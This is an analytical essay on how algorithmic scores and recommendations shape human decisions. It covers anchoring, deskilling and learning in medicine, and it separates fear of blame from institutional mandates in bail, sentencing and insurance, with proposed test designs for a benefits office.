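Before they had the tool, caseworkers in every office would have got about 12 of the 20 difficult files right. In the anchoring office, seeing the score now leads them to the wrong answer on half of those 12, but they do as well as before when it is hidden. In the learning office, they have learned from the scores which signs of ineligibility matter, and they keep most of the gain without the tool. In the deskilling office, they do worse without the tool than they did before they had it.

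A before-and-after comparison covers only the first two columns of figures, which are identical in all three offices.

### Showing one of two defensible scores

Two equally accurate models often disagree about the same person. If an office computes both scores and displays one at random, the difference in decisions shows how much the displayed score matters, and nobody gets a score from a model known to be worse. Suppose one model estimates an average risk of 20% for a group of applicants and the other estimates 30%. If Moreno's own estimates average 4 points higher when she sees the higher scores, she gives the score a weight of 0.4.

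Whether a weight of 0.4 amounts to anchoring depends on the score's accuracy, so the office also needs outcome data. A weight close to zero is easier to interpret because it rules out strong anchoring, whatever the score's accuracy.

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran this kind of test at a selective American university during its 2022 admissions round. They built two models by the same method, training one on the previous year's applicants and the other on the previous two years'. Each model scored applicants from 1 to 10 on their predicted chance of admission. The models gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants, and a lottery decided which score the admissions officers saw.

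Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so the true effect could easily be zero. If officers had been following the score, a five-point gap between the scores should have had a larger effect than a one-point gap, but the estimates switched between positive and negative as the gap grew.

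Lee and colleagues conclude that the data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. But the university admitted only about 4% of these applicants, so an increase of one point would mean roughly a quarter more offers. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against officers copying the score, but weaker evidence against their judgments shifting slightly towards it.

Lee and colleagues also could not tell from this result whether officers gave the score little weight or took it seriously but ignored small differences. When the models' scores differed, the gap averaged only about two points. An officer who treats a 6 and an 8 alike might still treat a 2 and a 9 very differently, and using the score that way could make officers' decisions more alike. The university presented the score as a rough guide to where to direct attention, never as a recommendation, so officers may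 have felt freer to disregard it than a caseworker who sees the word "refuse".

### Anchoring under time pressure

In the pathology experiment, Rosbach and colleagues found a much stronger response. When experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in an image, the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.41 without a time limit and 0.48 with a ten-second countdown. The researchers interpret this as an anchoring effect that time pressure makes worse.

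The increase may have been a reasonable adjustment to the experts' less reliable judgment under the countdown. Their unaided estimates missed by 13.6 percentage points on average without the countdown and by 15.3 with it, and people should rely more on advice when their own judgment becomes less reliable. If 0.41 was exactly the right weight to give the advice without the countdown, and the experts' errors were independent of the tool's, the right weight with the countdown would be about 0.47.

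The cases in which the tool was wrong are better evidence. Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so it matters whether an estimate falls above or below that threshold. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, an expert switched to the tool's side of the threshold. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. These 38 errors made up about 7% of all assisted estimates, even though the tool reduced the experts' average error.

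Harmful crossings were equally common with and without the countdown, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth with it (27.8 points) than without it (19.4 points). There were only 19 cases of each kind, so the difference could be partly luck.

Like the weights, the 7% probably overstates the tool's influence, because some experts would have crossed the line on a second attempt without advice. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how often this happens, and an office that runs a similar test should include one.

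### Following advice too little

Other experiments suggest that people's main mistake is to ignore good advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave radiologists AI predictions for some chest X-rays and not for others. The predictions did not consistently improve their diagnoses. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading. They also treated the two as independent although both came from the same image, so they could count some of the evidence twice.

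*Beyond AI advice* found a similar problem across ten datasets, which contain more than 41,000 decisions on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting faked videos. People switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right and their first answer was wrong, and they kept their first answer 80% of the time when it was right and the AI was wrong.

In every 100 cases, only the AI was right in about 21 and only the person was right in 13. The advice therefore corrected about 7 mistakes and caused between 2 and 3. Following the AI in every disagreement would have corrected 21 mistakes and caused 13, a net gain of 8 instead of 4 or 5.

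These people gave the advice too little weight overall, yet wrong advice still misled them one time in five. An analyst would report overreliance after looking only at cases where the tool was wrong, or stubbornness after looking only at cases where it was right. The analyst needs both kinds of case to tell whether people are good at choosing when to follow the advice.

Averages can also hide large differences between people. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks. AI assistance affected some radiologists very differently from others, and neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicted who would benefit. Less accurate radiologists didn't consistently gain more than accurate ones. Incorrect AI predictions lowered radiologists' accuracy.

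How a tool affects each person matters for variance because the tool narrows the gap in accuracy only if it helps weaker decision-makers more or harms stronger ones. If its effects are unrelated to skill, it may leave the gap unchanged or widen it. The average weight caseworkers give the AI's advice can hide these differences, so an office with enough files should estimate a weight for each caseworker.

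Cases with wrong scores also need a comparison group, because a case the tool gets wrong may be hard for anyone to judge. Faulty software caused the wrong scores in Allegheny County, but most tools make mistakes because a case is unusual or its evidence is misleading.

*Beyond AI advice* examined cases in which one person was right and the AI was wrong, then looked at the answers of other people who had never seen the AI's answer. These people gave the same wrong answer as the AI 53% of the time. In tasks like these, agreement with a wrong AI score is therefore weak evidence that somebody copied it.

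### Measuring common errors

To measure common error, an office can draw a random sample of files whose right answers it knows. Two people who see the score decide each file separately, and then two people who don't see it decide the same file separately. The analyst counts the files on which both members of a pair make the same mistake. If the pairs who see the score share more mistakes, the difficulty of the files can't be the reason.

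Overall agreement is a poor substitute for this count. Suppose two caseworkers each decide the same 200 files before their office buys a tool, and two other offices start from the same position.

| | Before the tool | After, with fewer mistakes | After, with copied mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes by each caseworker | 40 | 26 | 40 |
| Files on which both are wrong | 12 | 8 | 22 |
| Files on which they agree | 144 (72%) | 164 (82%) | 164 (82%) |

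Agreement rises by the same amount in both offices. In one, the caseworkers agree more because they are right more often. In the other, they are wrong as often as before, but more of their mistakes are now about the same applicants.

Two people may both reach the right answer just because each read the file properly. If they both reach the same wrong answer, something probably misled them both, and comparing them with pairs who worked without the tool helps to show whether the tool was the cause. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of a common influence when there are many possible answers. Two caseworkers may both refuse an eligible applicant by coincidence, but if they both put her in the same wrong benefit category out of twelve, they probably relied on the same information.

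The count of shared mistakes must also be adjusted for error rates, because people who make fewer mistakes will share fewer. If each of two caseworkers is wrong on 20% of files and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on 4%. If each is wrong on 10%, the figure falls to 1%. An analyst should compare the number of shared mistakes with the number expected by chance from the two error rates, and check whether the excess has grown.

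### Hiding the score

Hiding the score on a random share of files allows two comparisons. Comparing hidden files with ordinary ones from the same months shows what the tool contributes now. Comparing hidden files with files from before adoption shows whether unaided skill has changed, although changes in the applicants or the workload since then could distort the result.

An office can avoid that problem by introducing the tool gradually. It first gives the tool to half the staff, chosen by lottery. After a year, everyone decides a sample of files without it. If the staff who have been using the tool do worse than the rest, it has probably reduced their skill. If they do better, they have learned from it.

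The samples must be fairly large. If Moreno and Platt hide the score on a tenth of the 800 files they decide in a year, they will have 80 files between them. With accuracy around 80%, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points, so they could detect only a severe loss of skill.

### Deskilling in colonoscopy

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). The study compared unaided colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors before and after four Polish endoscopy centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen. After its introduction, the tool was on some days and off others. Detection in the unaided procedures fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

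The two figures are the shares of procedures in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. They cover 795 procedures in the three months before adoption and 648 in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

Deskilling would look like this, but other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists. Total procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients from the waiting lists may have had fewer growths, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), raised the increase in workload as an alternative explanation.

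Even with the tool switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of procedures, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before adoption. They may have lost skill, with the tool making up for only half of the loss. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered detection both with and without the tool.

The speed of the decline makes it less likely that the doctors lost their ability to recognize adenomas. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies before the study, and on average they used the tool in only about 40 to 60 procedures during it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the tool may become less motivated and less focused without it. This explanation seems more plausible, and the effect would probably be easier to reverse than a loss of ability.

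The study also found a fall in variance. Detection rates at the four centres ranged from 21.7% to 39.7% before adoption, and rates without AI ranged from 19.0% to 27.6% afterwards. The centres became more alike mainly because detection fell most at the two with the highest initial rates. Some of this may be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, and the centres' patients were not randomly assigned. Still, someone who measured only consistency would have recorded an improvement while doctors were finding fewer adenomas.

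Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, argue that doctors who have a reliable tool may practise detection less and put more effort into other tasks, such as inspecting the whole bowel lining. They consider this dangerous only if hospitals do not preserve the skills doctors need when the tool fails. In a published reply, three of the study's researchers call it hypothesis-generating and say trials are needed to determine whether the effect is real. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study.

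A later trial in Norway did not find the effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without an AI tool, then with one, then without it again. The researchers counted the procedures in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

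| | Before the tool | With the tool | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The tool helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no clear change between the first and last phases in either group.

This is weaker evidence against deskilling than it may seem. By the usual formula, a study needs nearly 1,400 procedures in each phase to have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 30% to 35%. The less experienced doctors performed 678 before they had the tool and 476 after its removal. Their last phase also came about a year and a half after the first, and the ordinary experience they gained over that time could have hidden a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible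 with anything from a fall of about five points to a small rise.

The two studies also differ in that the Polish doctors worked without the tool only on some days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear after a tool is gone. If so, an office that hides the score on occasional files may find a decline in skill that would fade if its staff worked without the tool for longer.

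The tool did little to narrow the differences in detection rates among the experienced Norwegian doctors. Their rates ranged from 11.6% to 37.3% before they had it and from 13.0% to 35.0% while they used it, though their patients may have differed.

Budzyń and colleagues point out that if doctors become worse at working alone, procedures without AI no longer show what care was like before the tool, which complicates any test of this kind. In the Polish centres, comparing procedures with and without AI from the same months suggests that the tool raised detection by 2.9 points. Comparing procedures with AI to those before adoption suggests that detection was 3.1 points lower with the tool. If a randomized trial makes only the first comparison, its result could be read as a benefit of the tool even if the tool had only reversed a decline it caused.

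### Learning from the tool

The lung-cancer experiments are the best evidence in this group that people can learn from AI, because they include a comparison with novices who never had it. He et al. randomly divided 240 medical novices into three groups of 80. One group had AI help with the first 15 scans and then lost it. On the remaining 15, this group was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the novices who worked alone throughout. The groups read the same scans under the same conditions, so a change in patients or workload can't explain the difference.

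AI also helped when novices saw it only in training. In an earlier experiment, some novices attended a 25-minute workshop that showed the AI's findings on ten example scans. They later diagnosed 71.0% of new scans correctly without help, compared with 67.8% for novices whose workshop had no AI. In the second experiment, a simpler version that showed only the suspicious spot and the probability of cancer also improved later accuracy.

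The novices who used the tool on the first 15 scans rejected 76% of its wrong diagnoses and only 14% of its right ones, so they were not simply deferring to it. They could check the AI's estimate against the whole scan, and they had a reason to, because the best performers won a cash prize. Caseworkers who see only a score and have ten minutes per file may learn much less.

These results are compatible with the Polish study. A novice can learn a lot from seeing where a tool finds cancer, while a doctor who has performed thousands of colonoscopies has little to learn from it and could lose an established habit. The same tool could therefore raise the unaided skill of new staff and lower that of senior staff, which would narrow the gap between them.

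The evidence on common errors is more mixed. Among novices who worked alone throughout, a person who misread one of the last 15 scans shared that mistake with about 32 of the 79 others. Among those who had used AI earlier, the figure was about 18. But this second group made far fewer mistakes, which alone would have reduced the figure to about 18. Their mistakes were about as concentrated on the same scans as those of the novices who worked alone.

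He and colleagues also calculated how often committees of three would be right by majority vote. After training without AI, a committee would be right 70.5% of the time, compared with 75.6% if its members' mistakes were independent. After training with AI, the figures were 73.3% and 79.7%. Training with AI made the committees more accurate, but shared mistakes lowered their accuracy by 6.4 percentage points instead of 5.1. An institution that relies on second opinions would therefore gain less from training with AI than the individual results suggest.

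By contrast, novices who had AI on screen during diagnosis lost only 2.3 points to shared mistakes. He and colleagues think people who see the tool's answer while working through a case compare it with their own reasoning and so keep more varied approaches. The benefit may not hold with a less accurate tool.

### When hiding the score would be unsafe

An office should not hide a score if doing so could cause serious harm that nobody would have time to correct. For example, if a hospital uses a tool to move scans with possible blood clots to the front of the queue, hiding its alerts could delay urgent treatment. A benefits office can take more risk with a decision it will review within a week, if it can repay anyone it wrongly refuses.

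It is often unclear whether hiding the tool puts people at a disadvantage. In their reply to critics, Budzyń and colleagues note that several randomized trials found better detection with AI, but many observational studies found no benefit. When the evidence is this divided, hiding the tool in a carefully monitored trial may be easier to justify than continuing to use it when nobody has established its value. If good evidence shows that the tool prevents serious harm, the office needs a different test.

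Deciders can record a judgment before seeing the score, then see the score before the decision takes effect. This protects the person whose case it is, and the first judgment still provides information about unaided skill. However, people may try less hard if they know that help is coming. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. The first judgments could therefore understate deciders' skill when they have no AI to rely on.

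The office can avoid this danger by testing staff on closed files with known outcomes, hiding the score on some and displaying a deliberately wrong one on others. It should never display a deliberately wrong score on a live case. Staff may behave differently, however, when nothing depends on their answers. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, either in routine work or in simulations, and separate audits of performance with and without it. If unaided performance on closed files has fallen badly, the office already has evidence of deskilling, and hiding the score on live files would be risky.

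Choosing between two defensible scores can still harm people. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment had a real consequence for applicants who drew the less favourable score, although the average effect on admission seems to have been small. An office that runs such a test should check the results as they come in, and stop if using one of the scores or withholding the score is clearly harming people.

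## Separating defensive conformity from institutional mandates

If Platt goes back to his old decisions whenever the office hides the score, he still has opinions of his own. But hiding the score doesn't show whether he changes his mind when he can see it or files decisions he disagrees with. In the second case, the cause could be defensive conformity or a mandate. The office needs to know which, because it can quickly repeal its own rules but has no power over the newspapers, voters or juries that might blame him.

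Suppose Platt wants to approve an applicant whom the tool advises him to refuse. If the office lets him override 15% of recommendations and he has used up his allowance, a mandate stops him. If he is free to override but expects trouble should the applicant turn out to be ineligible, fear of blame stops him. Many rules work in both ways. A form that he must fill in for every override takes him ten minutes and puts his name on a record that someone may look up later.

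The two causes leave different traces:

| Evidence | Under a mandate | Under defensive conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | A cap, ban or compulsory form applies to overrides | Staff may override freely on paper |
| Performance targets | Appraisals depend on agreement with the tool | No target mentions agreement |
| Approval steps | Supervisors reject overrides or take days to answer | Supervisors approve nearly every request, but few people ask |
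| Discipline records | Managers punish overriding itself | Managers punish overrides that end badly, but not bad decisions that followed the tool |
| Confidential second opinions | Differ from filed decisions wherever the rule applies | Differ most in cases likely to attract blame |
| More public scrutiny | Little change | Agreement with the tool rises |
| Repeal of the rule | Overrides return | Little change |

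To collect the confidential opinions, someone outside the office should take a random sample of recent files and ask each caseworker what they would have decided if nobody could trace the answer to them. Managers must never see individual replies. Caseworkers may claim more independence afterwards than they felt at the time, so their answers should be treated with some scepticism. How decisions shift when scrutiny or rules change is better evidence, because it shows what people do.

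### Kentucky's new recommendations

Albright (2025, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*) studied a Kentucky reform that changed the advice bail judges received but very little of the information. Kentucky has used algorithms to assess defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*. In 2011 its checklist scored each defendant from 0 to 24, with scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. A court officer phoned the judge, described the case and could mention the risk level but not the points, and the judge decided within a few minutes.

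From 8 June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. It recommended nothing for those at high risk, and the checklist stayed the same. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

The judges already knew the risk level, so this recommendation should have changed nothing if recommendations matter only because they tell judges about risk. Under Albright's other theory, a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging to the judge, who can point out that she followed the legislature's advice.

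A simplified version of her model shows how this could work. Suppose a judge expects 10 units of blame if someone she releases without money bail commits misconduct, and 1 unit of cost from setting money bail. She will release anyone whose risk is below 10%. A less anxious colleague expects only 4 units of blame for the same mistake, so his threshold is 25%. If the recommendation reduces the blame to 4 units for both of them, they will both use a threshold of 25%. The difference between them disappears, although neither has learned anything about any defendant. (Albright did not measure the spread between judges, so whether this happened in Kentucky is unknown.)

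Her data cover about 131,000 cases. The share of low- and moderate-risk cases in which judges required no money started at 31% and rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases, where the share hardly changed.

Her more cautious estimate uses cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk. After the reform, defendants just below the boundary were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. Part of that gap comes from the label "moderate" and from differences in past convictions, but both existed before the reform, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting the earlier gap leaves 6.2 points attributable to the recommendation, an increase of about 40% on a base of 16%.

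The information did change a little, because judges and officers could skip the risk level before June 2011 and had to discuss it afterwards. Albright estimated how often they had skipped it by looking at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. Crossing that boundary changed the rate of lenient bail by 7.9 points before the reform and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges had been using the risk level in about 80% of cases. Accounting for the other 20% could lower the recommendation's effect to 4.6 points, so she reports a rise of 30–40%. That range covers only this uncertainty, and the full margin of error is wider because the pre-reform figures come from less than three months of cases.

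The most persuasive check uses defendants who faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no risk factors. Hearing that they were "low risk" would have told the judge nothing new, yet the rate of lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

### Was it fear of blame?

These results are strong evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without changing anyone's estimate of risk, but weaker evidence that fear of blame is the reason. Albright's evidence for that reason consists of anecdotes, such as New York judges who said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. A more cautious version of her abstract, on the Minneapolis Fed's website, attributes the effect to a change in "the cost of certain decisions" and doesn't mention liability.

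Other explanations would produce the same pattern. Judges may have followed the recommendation because they thought elected lawmakers had the right to set the standard. The lawmakers were certainly asking for a change, since Albright calculates that a recommendation designed to match existing practice would have applied only to scores below 4, and theirs applied to scores below 14. Judges may also have taken the easier option on a short phone call, because setting money bail now required a reason and releasing someone no longer did. The effect would then come from a small mandate. But a requirement to say two words is too slight to explain much of the effect on its own, and judges still set money bail in roughly half the cases where the law recommended against it.

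The new law was about 150 pages long and also changed other things, including which offences police could make arrests for. Albright removed those offences from her data, and most of the other changes should have affected high-risk defendants too.

Even if blame is the right explanation, it may have worked in the opposite direction from defensive conformity. A judge who thought most defendants were safe to release, but set money bail to protect herself, was already deciding defensively before June 2011. The recommendation would have let her release them with less fear of blame. Her decisions would then have moved closer to her private opinions, and only a confidential survey could have shown this.

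An office can test for fear of blame more directly by changing who will see the recommendation. Suppose Moreno and Platt see the tool's recommendation on every file. For a random half of the files, the office tells them in advance that it will remove the recommendation before any supervisor or appeal panel reads the file. An outside researcher keeps the full record. The caseworkers have the same information and face the same rules throughout. If they override 5% of recommendations on the ordinary files and 12% on the others, the 7-point difference measures how much they adjust their decisions because reviewers will see the recommendation.

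### Elections and lawsuits

Judicial elections change the scrutiny judges face while the recommendation tool stays the same. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) compared bail judges who faced reelection with colleagues who did not. Just before the election, those facing reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

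The timing is hard to explain by learning, because a judge who had learned that the tool was right about these defendants would have no reason to disregard that after the election. It doesn't fit a mandate either, because the rules were the same all year. An analyst who looked only at the override log for the months before the election would have seen fewer releases against the tool's advice and might have concluded that the judges had come to trust it.

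The study cannot easily separate fear of defying the tool from fear of releasing dangerous people. A judge who wants to look tough before an election might detain more high-risk defendants even without a tool. Isolating the recommendation's effect would require comparing defendants just above and just below the score at which the advice changes to "detain". The number of judges, which matters more here than the number of cases, is also modest. Angelova and colleagues had 38,953 cases but only 55 judges, 17 of whom were up for reelection.

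Defensive conformity doesn't always reduce variance. The two groups of judges had average release rates of 84% and 83%, so the gap between them would have grown when one group temporarily became harsher.

Doctors may have to defend their decisions to a jury. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI, compared with about 73% when an AI tool had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had rejected the finding. When the tool had also missed the bleed, 50% sided with the patient, and the difference from 56% could be due to chance.

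A radiologist who worries about lawsuits has a clear reason not to dismiss an AI tool's alert, but gets little protection from agreeing with the tool that a scan is clear. If fear of liability were causing a fall in variance, we would expect radiologists to converge mainly on the scans the tool flags. The experiment in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) found that accepting an AI tool's advice reduced the risk of liability when the tool recommended standard care, but rejecting advice to give unusual care offered no similar protection.

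Both experiments measured what jurors think, which doctors may not know or act on. There is little direct evidence that doctors change their decisions because of what jurors might think. Albright quotes a school therapist on the difficulty of ignoring an algorithm's warning: "you're just going to let them go?" This is a believable account of the pressure, but it comes from only one person.

### The federal sentencing guidelines

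The best evidence on mandates comes from the US federal sentencing guidelines, which did not involve AI. Until 1987, federal judges could choose almost any sentence up to the legal maximum. The guidelines replaced this discretion with a grid of 258 boxes, based on the seriousness of the crime and the offender's record. Each box gave a sentencing range whose top was only about 25% above its bottom, and judges could leave the range only in limited circumstances.

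Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999), in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, examined 77,201 cases that courts had assigned to judges at random. The expected difference between two judges' average sentences fell from 17% (4.9 months) in 1986–87 to 11% (3.9 months) in 1988–93.

The gap between judges fell by about a third as a percentage of the average sentence, from 17% to 11%, but by only a fifth in months, from 4.9 to 3.9. The two declines differ because the average sentence rose from 29 months to 35, counting people who received no prison time as zero. If the average had stayed at 29 months, the later gap would have been about 3.2 months. The percentage better measures whether judges became more alike relative to the sentences they were giving, but the gap in months matters more to a defendant who does not yet know which judge he will get.

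The guidelines probably caused much, but not necessarily all, of this fall. In 1986 Congress had introduced long minimum sentences for drug crimes, which also narrowed the range of sentences judges could choose. Anderson and colleagues suspect that these minimums contributed substantially to the fall. The biggest drop came by 1988–89, when judges were using the guidelines in only about half of newly filed cases. Turnover and changes in the types of crime don't explain the fall, since it also appeared among judges who served throughout and after adjustment for the mix of offences. But one comparison of the same judges, which left out 1988 as a transition year, found a much smaller drop that could have been due to chance.

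The fall may also overstate what changed for prisoners. Before the guidelines, parole officials used a similar grid to decide when most people left prison. They may have evened out some differences between judges, so time served may have varied less than the sentences judges announced.

In a 1996 survey that Anderson and colleagues cite, 73% of district judges said mandatory guidelines were unnecessary. The guidelines had made their sentences more alike, but most judges still objected to the rule, as one would expect under a mandate.

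### When the guidelines became advisory

In January 2005 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Booker* that the federal sentencing guidelines could only be advisory. Two further decisions in December 2007 made it harder for appeal courts to overturn a sentence outside the recommended range. In *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, Yang (2013) used 270,334 randomly assigned cases to measure how the differences between judges changed. Each figure below is a standard deviation between judges in the same courthouse.

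| | Sentence length, all cases | Sentence length, no mandatory minimum | Rate of sentences below the range, without a prosecutor's request | Share of cases with a mandatory minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2000 to April 2003 | 2.6 months | 1.6 months | 4.3 points | 2.3 points |
| May 2003 to January 2005 | 4.0 months | 3.2 months | 3.2 points | 1.9 points |
| January 2005 to November 2007 | 4.7 months | 2.4 months | 5.9 points | 2.4 points |
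| December 2007 to September 2009 | 5.3 months | 3.3 months | 7.4 points | 3.5 points |

Yang's main finding is that disparities doubled after the guidelines became advisory. In the first column they rise from 2.6 months to 5.3, but half of that increase came before the *Booker* decision. Without cases that carried a mandatory minimum, the disparity in the final period is almost the same as in the last period under binding guidelines.

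The third column is better evidence that the rule mattered, because it covers the choice that judges controlled most directly. In 2003 Congress told appeal courts to review departures from the guidelines more strictly, and judges became more alike in how often they sentenced below the guideline range. They became less alike after *Booker*, and even less alike after the 2007 decisions. The spread more than doubled between the strictest period and the loosest. If a rule limits a choice, the spread in that choice should narrow when the rule tightens and widen when it loosens, as it did here.

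Yang's figures can't be compared directly with those from the earlier study by Anderson and colleagues, so they don't show whether disparity returned to its level before the guidelines, as Kahneman said noise did. Yang measured sentence length only among people who went to prison and adjusted for the details of each case, while Anderson and colleagues included dismissals and acquittals.

### Discretion held by prosecutors

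The last column of the table covers charges that carry a mandatory minimum sentence. Prosecutors, not judges, decide whether to bring these charges. If prosecutors made every such decision before the court randomly assigned a judge, each judge would get about the same share of these cases. But the shares differed from judge to judge, and the differences grew after 2007.

Prosecutors can add charges by obtaining a new indictment after they know who the judge is. Patrick Fitzgerald, a US attorney, told the Sentencing Commission that prosecutors were far less willing to forgo a mandatory minimum when they expected a sentence well below the guidelines. Yang concludes in the published version of the study, *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (2014), that prosecutors appear to apply mandatory minimums selectively, depending on the judge.

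Some of the apparent disagreement between judges therefore comes from prosecutors reacting to them, but it is hard to say how much. In the final period, leaving out cases with a mandatory minimum reduces the spread in sentence length from 5.3 months to 3.3. But these cases also tend to carry longer sentences, so removing them would shrink any spread measured in months.

Prosecutors had influence under the binding guidelines as well. A judge could give a lower sentence to a defendant who had helped investigators, but only if the prosecutor asked for it. Judges eventually granted such reductions in nearly 20% of cases. The prosecution and defense could also agree on a version of the facts that led to the sentencing range they wanted. The court would then record a sentence that complied with the guidelines, even if the agreed facts were inaccurate.

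A mandate can make one group of decision-makers more alike while moving the choice to people nobody is measuring. If the benefits office required its caseworkers to follow the tool, the gap between Moreno and Platt would vanish. The staff who type in applicants' income and work history would then decide many of the cases, so the office would need to compare those staff with one another too.

### Targets and explanations

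An institution can impose a mandate by setting a target, without forbidding anything. In November 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported for the health news site STAT on naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimated how long patients would need in rehabilitation after leaving hospital. According to internal documents, the company's target for 2023 was to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the algorithm predicted. Former employees said they risked discipline, including dismissal, if they missed the target.

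A target this tight leaves almost no room for judgment. Suppose an employee manages 20 patients, each with a predicted stay of 20 days. The total is 400 days, so a 1% margin is 4 days. If one patient needs an extra week, the employee misses the target unless another patient leaves early. If employees with comparable patients all met such a target, their averages could differ by no more than about 2%, whatever they thought of the predictions. The target would be enough to explain their similarity, without learning or anchoring.

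UnitedHealth disputes that the tool makes coverage decisions. A spokesperson for Optum, which includes naviHealth, called it "a guide" for informing providers and families about the care a patient may need, and said that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the member's plan terms, as reported in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The two accounts could both be true, because an algorithm can have no formal role in a decision while the people who prepare that decision are held accountable for each day of care beyond its prediction. An analyst should therefore ask for appraisal forms and discipline records as well as the official policy.

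Some of this evidence may come out in a lawsuit that patients' families filed against UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in 2023. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over at least some documents in six of the seven categories the plaintiffs had asked about, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The case was still far from trial that summer. In *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), filed on 17 August, the plaintiffs objected to a new defence that UnitedHealth had raised only weeks before expert reports were due. Motions on whether the case could proceed as a class action were still to come.

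China's courts reportedly use a softer requirement. The South China Morning Post reported in July 2022 that judges had to consult an AI system on every case and explain in writing if they rejected its recommendation. That December, the Supreme People's Court said in guidance that AI output was for reference only and that judges remained responsible for their decisions. Judges are therefore formally free to disagree, but the explanation takes time and creates a record others can inspect, so a low rate of disagreement could reflect honest agreement, fear or a wish to avoid the paperwork.

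An office that requires a written explanation only for overrides can test whether the extra paperwork leads staff to agree with the tool. For a random set of files, it could require an explanation for every decision, so that agreeing takes as much work as overriding. If overrides rise in those files, staff had been agreeing partly to save time. If they don't, the office should look next at who reads the explanations.

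### Bunching and rebound

When nobody will provide the rule, or managers describe a strict limit as a loose guideline, the override rates may still show whether a limit is restricting people. Suppose six caseworkers handle large, comparable caseloads. The table shows the percentage of recommendations each one overrides in three situations.

| Caseworker | No pressure | Limit of 15% | Fear of blame |
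|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| C | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| D | 18 | 15 | 9 |
| E | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| F | 26 | 15 | 13 |

A 15% limit on overrides and fear of blame both reduce the gap between the highest and lowest override rates from 22 points to 11. The limit affects only the three people who would have exceeded it, and their rates cluster at 15%. Fear of blame halves everyone's override rate without producing a cluster. Real fear would affect people less evenly, but it would give them no reason to stop at 15%.

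Virginia's pretrial officers, who have a 15% limit on overrides, would be well suited to this check. With 100 cases each, officers who aim for 15% will often finish 3 or 4 points away from it by chance, which blurs the bunching. If they keep count, the bunching will be sharper, and a second sign should appear in the timing of overrides. Officers who have nearly used up their allowance will override less towards the end of each counting period, then more when the next one starts.

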